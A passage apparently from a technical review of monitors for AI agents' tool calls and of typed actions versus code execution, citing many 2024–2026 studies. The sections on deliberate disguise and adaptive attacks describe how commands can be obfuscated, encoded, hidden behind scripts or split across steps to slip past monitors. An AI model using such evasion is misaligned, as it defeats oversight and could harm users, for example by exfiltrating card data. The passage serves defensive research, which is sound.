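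A test that withheld the user's request from Gemini helps explain this. On AgentHarm, removing the thought as well lowered Gemini's detection rate by 4.4 points. Removing the thought caused no such loss when Gemini had the request. This suggests that Gemini uses the rationale as a substitute when the request is missing, which fits the data better than Demirkiran and Ernstberger's broader conclusion that monitors read intent from the rationale. They ran this control only on Gemini, so it doesn't explain why the specialised monitors changed.

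The experiment shows that a rationale can influence a verdict, but not how far an agent could exploit this, because the thoughts in these recordings were not written to deceive the monitor.

### Skill with structured data

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, suggest why general models might cope better with changes of form. They took correct recordings of agents using tools and had a program insert one fault into each, such as a call that passes a secret key to a weather tool. They then tested 13 general models and 7 specialised monitors on more than 1,000 recordings, and compared the results with models' scores on other benchmarks.

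Scores on the monitoring task correlated at 0.79 with skill at handling structured data and 0.63 with programming skill, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They correlated at only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its safety rules. Resistance to jailbreaks was therefore almost no help in predicting how well a monitor judged tool calls.

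The correlation may partly reflect the choice of faults. Seven of the twelve categories concern invented or inconsistent tools and arguments, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Spotting these requires comparing a call with a schema, so skill with structured data would probably help. The study also compared different models instead of changing the format for the same model. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did change the format, and their results support a weaker version of the claim, since a specialised monitor that read JSON well could not necessarily read a shell command.

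The monitors' accuracy also depended on the form of the question. When Chen and colleagues asked for a simple verdict of safe or unsafe, most monitors had a balanced accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. General models tended to call nearly everything unsafe, while several specialised ones called nearly everything safe. The score of one model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 48% to 84% when it had to choose between "benign" and four kinds of risk. Part of the monitors' apparent failure to detect danger may therefore come from a vague instruction.

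Training specialised monitors on several forms of the same case may make them more stable. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a user's prompt, a model's response, a longer conversation, and recordings of one agent and of several agents. They trained a small monitor to classify each version correctly and to form similar internal representations of versions of the same case.

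They also trained it to be less confident when its answers varied between versions. For version i of a case, the target for its confidence was

rᵢ = average of pⱼ(y) over the other versions j,

where pⱼ(y) is the probability the monitor gave to the correct label y. If the monitor was 95% confident about one version but gave the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the others, training pushed its confidence down. This matters for products that send uncertain cases to a person, because a monitor that is wrong and very confident never asks for help.

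The training raised the monitor's F1 score by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. Its score on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points. The starting model was built to moderate chat, so some of the gain probably came simply from training on agent recordings. Pham and colleagues also changed more than how an action was written, so their result doesn't directly show that this training would have prevented TS-Guard's problem with shell commands.

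### Kinds of deliberate disguise

The rewritten actions in these tests were meant to be readable. An agent, or an outsider who controls what the agent reads, may instead deliberately choose a form that the monitor will misread.

Unusual spacing, quoting or word order can keep a command from matching a pattern without changing what the shell does. Encoding puts part of the action in another representation, which a program converts back when the command runs. In both cases the monitor usually has all the information it needs but must interpret it correctly, which a language model may do where a pattern fails.

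With indirection, the text refers to the operation without stating it. The hotel's agent might run a script called `tidy-up` that cancels booking 4127. The command doesn't contain the word "cancel" or the booking number, so even a perfect reading of it wouldn't reveal the cancellation. The monitor has to open the script, or check the request when it reaches the booking system.

An agent can also split an action across steps. It might copy guests' card details into a file called `notes` and upload `notes` an hour later. Neither step looks especially dangerous alone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* explains that a monitor that judges one command at a time cannot detect an action that exists only across several commands, even with better patterns. The monitor needs a record of earlier steps, or labels that follow the data as it moves.

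Chen and colleagues found that monitors were more accurate on recordings with 15 or more steps than on those with about five. This is encouraging for monitors that read the whole history, but each recording contained a single fault that a program had inserted at a particular point, so the study did not test harm spread over many harmless-looking steps.

None of these features proves bad intent. Developers use variables, scripts and encoded data every day, and an agent that prepares a file in one step and uploads it in another is usually doing its assigned task. A monitor that blocked every indirect command would prevent coding agents from doing much of their intended work.

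Surveys and advisories published in 2026 found that many products' filters interpret commands differently from the shell. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes one of these surveys and advisories.

### When someone searches for a miss

An accuracy score is an average over a fixed set of cases, but an attacker can keep looking for one case that works. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of the possible versions of a dangerous action. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one version gets through would be 2% with one attempt, 6% with three and 64% with fifty. Real attempts aren't independent. Similar versions will often get the same verdict, which makes a search less likely to succeed, but the attacker can also learn from each blocked attempt.

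Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps. Auto mode, for example, goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row. Such limits are less useful if an attacker can get the same monitor and search privately for wording that gets past it, as anyone can when the model's weights are public.

An average can also hide changes in which actions a monitor misses. Llama caught slightly more of AgentDojo's dangerous actions in the shell form than in JSON, but it missed nine that it had caught in JSON. Some of those misses are probably due to chance, given how often Llama's verdicts changed under the placebo. But the nine misses would matter more than the improved average to an attacker who could choose the form.

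An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared adaptive attacks with fixed ones on several defences against planted instructions. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of the defences that had done best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 cases selected as vulnerable.

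Giving an attacker more attempts doesn't always help. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested a defence that examines what caused an agent to make a tool call. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 attempts per case made attacks on earlier defences more successful, but not attacks on AttriGuard. The test used 61 AgentDojo cases, and the same paper proposed the defence and designed the attack, so another team might find weaknesses it missed.

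There is even less evidence about monitors that enforce written policies. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published adaptive test, of Progent. Progent withstood it, but the test used a single attack template.

The tests of command monitors have the same gap. Liu and colleagues generated 600 commands and gave the same ones to every monitor. This made the comparison fair, but they did not revise commands that a monitor blocked. Apollo's work on auto mode came closer to testing an attacker who adapts, since Apollo wrote new attacks after Anthropic had strengthened the monitor.

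*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that most evaluations also leave out false positives. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

### Normalising a command before judging it

A developer can convert actions to one standard form before the monitor reads them, which is called normalisation, instead of training the monitor to recognise every form. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a forty-line parser that turns their Python and shell versions of actions back into the original tool name and JSON arguments. The monitor then receives the same input as before the rewriting, so it gives its original verdict, apart from chance variation. The parser removed increases of 21 to 47 points in false-positive rates without retraining.

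The parser works because the rewriting was designed to be reversible. It couldn't do the same for arbitrary code, and it isn't presented as a defence against an attacker. It also restores only the original text of the call, so if a tool called `tidy-up` cancels bookings, the parser will still return `tidy-up`.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) normalises commands that may be disguised. It keeps the original command and produces further versions of it, for example by decoding characters, joining pieces of quoted text and replacing variables with their values. If a line sets `ID` to 4127 and then cancels booking `$ID`, one version will have 4127 in place of `$ID`. AgentTrust only edits the text and never runs any part of the command, because running it could cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent.

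It then applies 42 patterns and 170 rules to every version and keeps the most severe result. If N(c) is the set of versions it produces from a command c, the verdict is

V(c) = the most severe of v(x), for x in {c} ∪ N(c).

The rules always check the original as well as any converted versions, so a bad conversion can't hide a danger that they would have found in the original. For the same reason, an extra version can add a false alarm but can't remove one.

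Yang tested AgentTrust on 630 commands and other actions, of which 344 were dangerous and about 95 were disguised. In the table, a miss is a dangerous action that the monitor would have let run, and a false alarm is any response to a harmless action other than allowing it.

| Monitor | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 regular expressions | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
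| AgentTrust without its normaliser | 15.7% | not reported | 2.05 ms |
| AgentTrust | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2.04 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1,271 ms |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |

The normaliser reduced the number of missed actions from about 54 to 22 and added almost no delay. It made no difference on a separate set of 300 actions. Few of those were disguised, so this result is expected if the normaliser helps by uncovering disguised commands.

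DeepSeek-V3 missed fewer dangerous actions than AgentTrust, although Yang writes that AgentTrust did better on every measure. DeepSeek-V3 did this while reading the original text, but it took over a second. Combining the two missed the fewest dangerous actions. The combined system blocks whatever AgentTrust blocks and sends everything else to DeepSeek-V3, so the median delay is low, but an action that reaches the model takes about 1.6 seconds.

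The 6.4% is probably too favourable. When one of the 630 actions revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. Yang also wrote the test and the monitor, and nobody searched for new disguises after the rules were final. The comparison of the monitor with and without the normaliser is more reliable because both versions had the same rules, but the size of the difference depends on the number and kinds of disguised commands Yang chose for the test.

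A normaliser also can't fully convert every command. AgentTrust doesn't work out the output of most nested commands, and in four of the errors Yang examined, it had removed only the outer layer of a disguise. In Yang's example, AgentTrust responded with a warning, which still lets the command run. If no rule or pattern matches, AgentTrust allows the action by default. Users can change the default to review, but that would also send every harmless command without a matching rule to a person.

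A safer monitor rejects any command that still contains something it can't resolve, as Li's checker for a strict subset of Bash does. An agent doing honest work should usually be able to rewrite a rejected command more plainly.

The action that runs should also be the one the monitor resolved, as it is with Li's checker. AgentTrust judges converted versions of a command, but the shell receives the original text, so the two could still parse the command differently.

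Normalising commands one at a time can't reveal an action split across several. AgentTrust has a separate component that looks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Switching this component off changed none of the accuracy results, because the tests judged each action alone and cleared the history between actions. Whether the component works has not yet been measured, though Yang plans a test with multi-step sequences.

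## What typed actions cost, and what they leave as text

Normalisers and strict parsers are necessary because agents can write the same command in many forms. A developer could avoid most of the normalising and parsing by offering only typed actions, but many don't. Some worry that strict formats make models less accurate, and others want agents to do more than a fixed list of tools allows.

### The dispute over strict formats

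In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, an early measurement of the effect on accuracy, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had five models answer questions either in prose or in a format such as JSON. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76% correctly in prose but 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku from 87% to 23%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a set list of answers, JSON did about as well as prose and sometimes better. Choosing a tool from a list is more like classification than arithmetic.

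Some of the drops have simple explanations. Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause overall, but report that 60% of Claude's JSON answers to the maths problems failed to parse. On another task, which involved joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in JSON mode, so it answered before doing any working.

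The makers of Outlines, a library for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. In it, Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B and got slightly higher scores with constrained decoding than without it: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the last-letter task, and 44% against 41% on a shuffled-objects task. Kurt also found that one of the original prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema.

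The criticism of that prompt is fair, but the new results are weak evidence of an improvement. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so four percentage points is six questions. The choice of parser made a much bigger difference. Kurt rescored one set of the original prose answers and found 35% correct with a strict regular expression, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser, and 61% with a few looser regular expressions.

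### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

This dispute conflates two ways that structured output might lower accuracy. A prompt that asks for JSON may distract the model from the problem, and constrained decoding may then push it towards a worse answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately by testing each model in prose, with a request for a format, and with the same request plus constrained decoding. In six open models, the request lowered accuracy on maths, science and logic questions by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy from the request.

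Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show mathematically when enforcement can't do harm. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and the schema permits the correct answer y*. If P(y*) is the probability of that answer without the constraint, the probability with it is

P′(y*) = P(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where Z_t is the share of the model's probability at step t that goes to permitted tokens. No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. That guarantee disappears if the schema leaves out the right action, as the hotel's schema did with refunds.

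The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes inside the constrained text, because the constraint may change that reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. Reasoning inside a JSON field was less dependable. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside the JSON, with large differences between prompts, and 92% when it reasoned in prose before filling in the JSON. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better when it reasoned inside the JSON.

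Other measurements attribute more of the loss to enforcing a format than to asking for it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking three open models for JSON had effects on accuracy ranging from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35%, but that a weaker model rose from zero to 75%.

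These drops are consistent with the proof if the constraint also changed the models' reasoning. For example, a grammar that permits only a JSON object could prevent a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Given these results, a developer has to test whether enforcement lowers the particular model's performance.

Enforcement can also hide a failure. When Lee and colleagues made GPT-5.4-nano write its maths answers in XML, another structured format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. In some cases it filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema", and expects it to be a particular problem for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. An agent's call that would have failed to parse without enforcement may therefore reach the monitor as a valid call for the wrong action.

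### Reasoning before filling in the schema

If the problem is reasoning and formatting at the same time, the model can reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in prose and then convert the answer in a second pass. Across 72 combinations of model, task and format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2. Letting the models think before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 but reduced it in 11.

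Nguyen and colleagues found that the second pass nearly doubled the number of tokens, whereas switching from prose to constrained JSON within one response added fewer than 15. The second pass also has to extract the answer from the first, and Tam and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B occasionally made mistakes at this step.

Many agents reason before they fill in a schema, and software such as XGrammar-2 applies the schema only once the tool call begins. The losses on maths problems therefore probably overstate how much typed actions hurt an agent's performance. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling.

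### Tool calls in plain words

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tested a method of tool use in which the model receives a list of tools in ordinary language and writes YES or NO beside each one. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the models chose exactly the right tools 87.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for ordinary structured calls. Accuracy rose by an average of 26 points for open models and 11 for commercial ones.

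None of the tools took any arguments, so a hotel agent in this test could choose to cancel a booking but not say which one. The method also had the model think first and consider every tool in turn, which may explain much of the gain. A JSON schema with one true-or-false field per tool would capture the same decisions. The YES/NO list is also a fixed format, simple enough for a regular expression to parse.

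In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models and reported an average gain of 14.9 points. They scored a condition as 0% correct if at least 70 of its 80 trials returned errors. Without that rule, which affected only two models, the gain is 10.4 points.

Results for individual models also differed widely between the two studies. Kimi K2 gained more than 50 points in the first and lost 0.6 in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 12 points in the first and lost 34 in the second, though the second figure comes from incomplete data. A change of format alone can't explain differences this large. The serving software may be part of the reason, since vLLM had at first lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls. GPT-5 gained only 6.2 points in the first study and 1.6 in the second, so there seems to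 be little reason to abandon structured calls for strong models.

### Why developers let agents write code

The second objection to typed actions is that they make some jobs slow and awkward. Suppose a conference is called off, and the hotel's agent has to cancel the booking of every delegate who hasn't arrived. With typed calls, the model has to read the list of bookings and write a separate cancellation for each one. In Python, it can write a loop:

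```python
for booking in find_bookings(group="conference"):
    if booking.arrival > today():
        cancel_booking(booking_id=booking.id)
```

The same three lines work for three bookings or three hundred, and the list never has to pass through the model. Code can also feed one tool's result straight into another. Wang and colleagues argued for this approach in *CodeAct* (2024). *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that *CodeAct* found up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that need several tools.

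In late 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Anthropic both promoted applying the idea to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai argue that models are better at code than at tool calls because their training data contains far more real code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* focuses on how much text a model has to read, since most programs load every tool's description at the start and pass every result through the model. In Anthropic's example, loading only the needed descriptions cuts 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but the article doesn't explain how the figures were measured.

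Cloudflare later applied the method to its own developer interface, which has over 2,500 operations. In a second post, *Code Mode*, Carey reports that describing them all as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens, compared with about 1,000 for two tools that accept code. That comparison leaves out the code the agent then writes and the results it reads. Cloudflare has since made code the default in a product that connects agents to many tool servers (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). OpenAI also supports free-text input, through the "custom tools" described in its developer guide, *Function calling*.

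Token savings are smaller but still large when researchers compare the same tasks. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% less token overhead after replacing separate tools with one that runs Python. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), code reduced tokens by 84% for a Qwen model, 70% for Gemma and 90% for Nemotron. It also raised Qwen's success rate by 13 points and Nemotron's by 19, but Gemma's showed no clear change.

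Patel and colleagues compared JSON calls with Python in 14 commercial models on 309 tasks. Eleven of the models did at least as well with Python as with JSON. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | JSON calls | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

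GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse in Python because they wrote the characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break. Python's advantage was greatest, at 18.8 points, for chains of at least 12 calls. But the tools in this test only returned their arguments, and the model had to work out intermediate results from its own knowledge. The test therefore shows that recent models can write correct calls in Python, but it doesn't measure how well their scripts handle real results.

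### A typed call in name only

The code usually reaches the harness inside a typed call. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, the model calls a tool named `execute`, whose `command` field contains a shell command, which in turn contains a Python script. Each of Carey's two tools has a single field, a string named `code`. With a tool of this kind, the hotel's agent could make either of these calls:

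```json
{"name": "execute", "arguments": {"command": "view-booking --booking-id 4127"}}
{"name": "execute", "arguments": {"command": "cancel-booking --booking-id 4127"}}
```

Both fit the schema, which requires only a string in a field named `command`. Constrained decoding would ensure correct quotation marks and braces around the command, but it wouldn't restrict what the command does.

Narrow tools can accept free text too. A `send_email` tool might restrict the recipient to the guest's own address, but the body of the message would still be a string. A monitor looking for another guest's card number would have to read the body.

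### Four middle courses

A developer has options besides a short list of tools or an unrestricted shell. The table compares four designs for the hotel. In each, the monitor's information depends on the harness or sandbox working correctly.

| Design | What the monitor knows for certain | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool for cancellations | The operation and the booking number | Whether the guest asked for it |
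| Command field with a strict grammar | The program's name and its arguments | What that program does |
| Code that can act only through typed functions | Each outside operation and its values, at the moment of the call | Which calls will follow |
| Shell in a sandbox | Which files and servers the command can reach | What a permitted request does on the server |

Narrow tools suit operations that are frequent or dangerous. OpenAI advises developers to design them so that a call can't express an invalid state. For example, a light-switch tool with separate `on` and `off` fields would accept a call that sets both to true. OpenAI also recommends leaving out any value the program already has. The hotel could offer `cancel_current_booking()` with no arguments and have the harness supply 4127 from the guest's session. The model could no longer select the wrong booking, though it could still cancel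 when the guest wanted only a later arrival. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, so a developer can't easily cover every job with narrow tools.

A grammar can narrow a string field without replacing it. In Kurt's last-letter test, a pattern restricted the answer to four capital letters. The hotel could similarly require every command to match

```text
(view|cancel)-booking --booking-id [0-9]{4}
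```

This grammar excludes variables, redirections and second commands. A larger grammar could cover the strict subset of shell that a monitor can parse. The agent would then write only commands the monitor could read, which should reduce the permission prompts that complicated scripts cause. As with any mask, an agent that needs something outside the grammar may produce a permitted command that does the wrong thing. The monitor also needs to identify which program will run under the name `cancel-booking`.

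Typed functions let an agent keep its loops and variables. In Varda and Pai's design, the agent's code runs in a sandbox with no internet access and can reach outside services only by calling functions that the developer provides. Each call goes to a supervising program, which holds the access keys and forwards the call to the right service. If the hotel put its monitor in that program, the monitor would receive the conference script's request to cancel booking 4127, then its request for the next booking, each with the actual number in place of the variable, so it wouldn't have to interpret the Python.

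It also couldn't tell how many more cancellations were coming. If it blocked the fortieth, the first thirty-nine would already have taken effect. The supervising program could collect the calls and submit them for approval as a batch, but only when no call depends on the result of an earlier one.

This design works only if the code has no other way to act. Patel and colleagues also gave their models typed Python functions, but ran the scripts in an ordinary shell process, where a script could also use the rest of Python. The functions must be specific, too. Carey's `execute` tool gives the code one general function for sending any request to Cloudflare, so a monitor would receive a method such as `DELETE` and an address, and would need Cloudflare's published description of the interface to tell what the request does.

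Offering fewer functions for each task limits the possible operations further. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a small model selected an average of 2.6 tools per task and left out a necessary one in 3 of 119 test cases. Adding this selection to code brought no confirmed improvement over code alone, but a hotel might still want it, because a script that only writes a report doesn't need access to `cancel_booking`.

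Some work, such as installing software or debugging a program, is too varied for any of these restrictions and needs a real shell. A sandbox can limit what the shell reaches, but if it allows connections to the booking server, the shell can probably cancel bookings as well as view them. The hotel could prevent this by keeping the booking system's password outside the sandbox and giving it only to the cancellation tool. The agent could still analyse exported booking data freely in the shell, but every cancellation would have to go through the typed tool. Cancelling three hundred conference bookings would again take three hundred calls, unless the hotel built a tool for cancelling a group.
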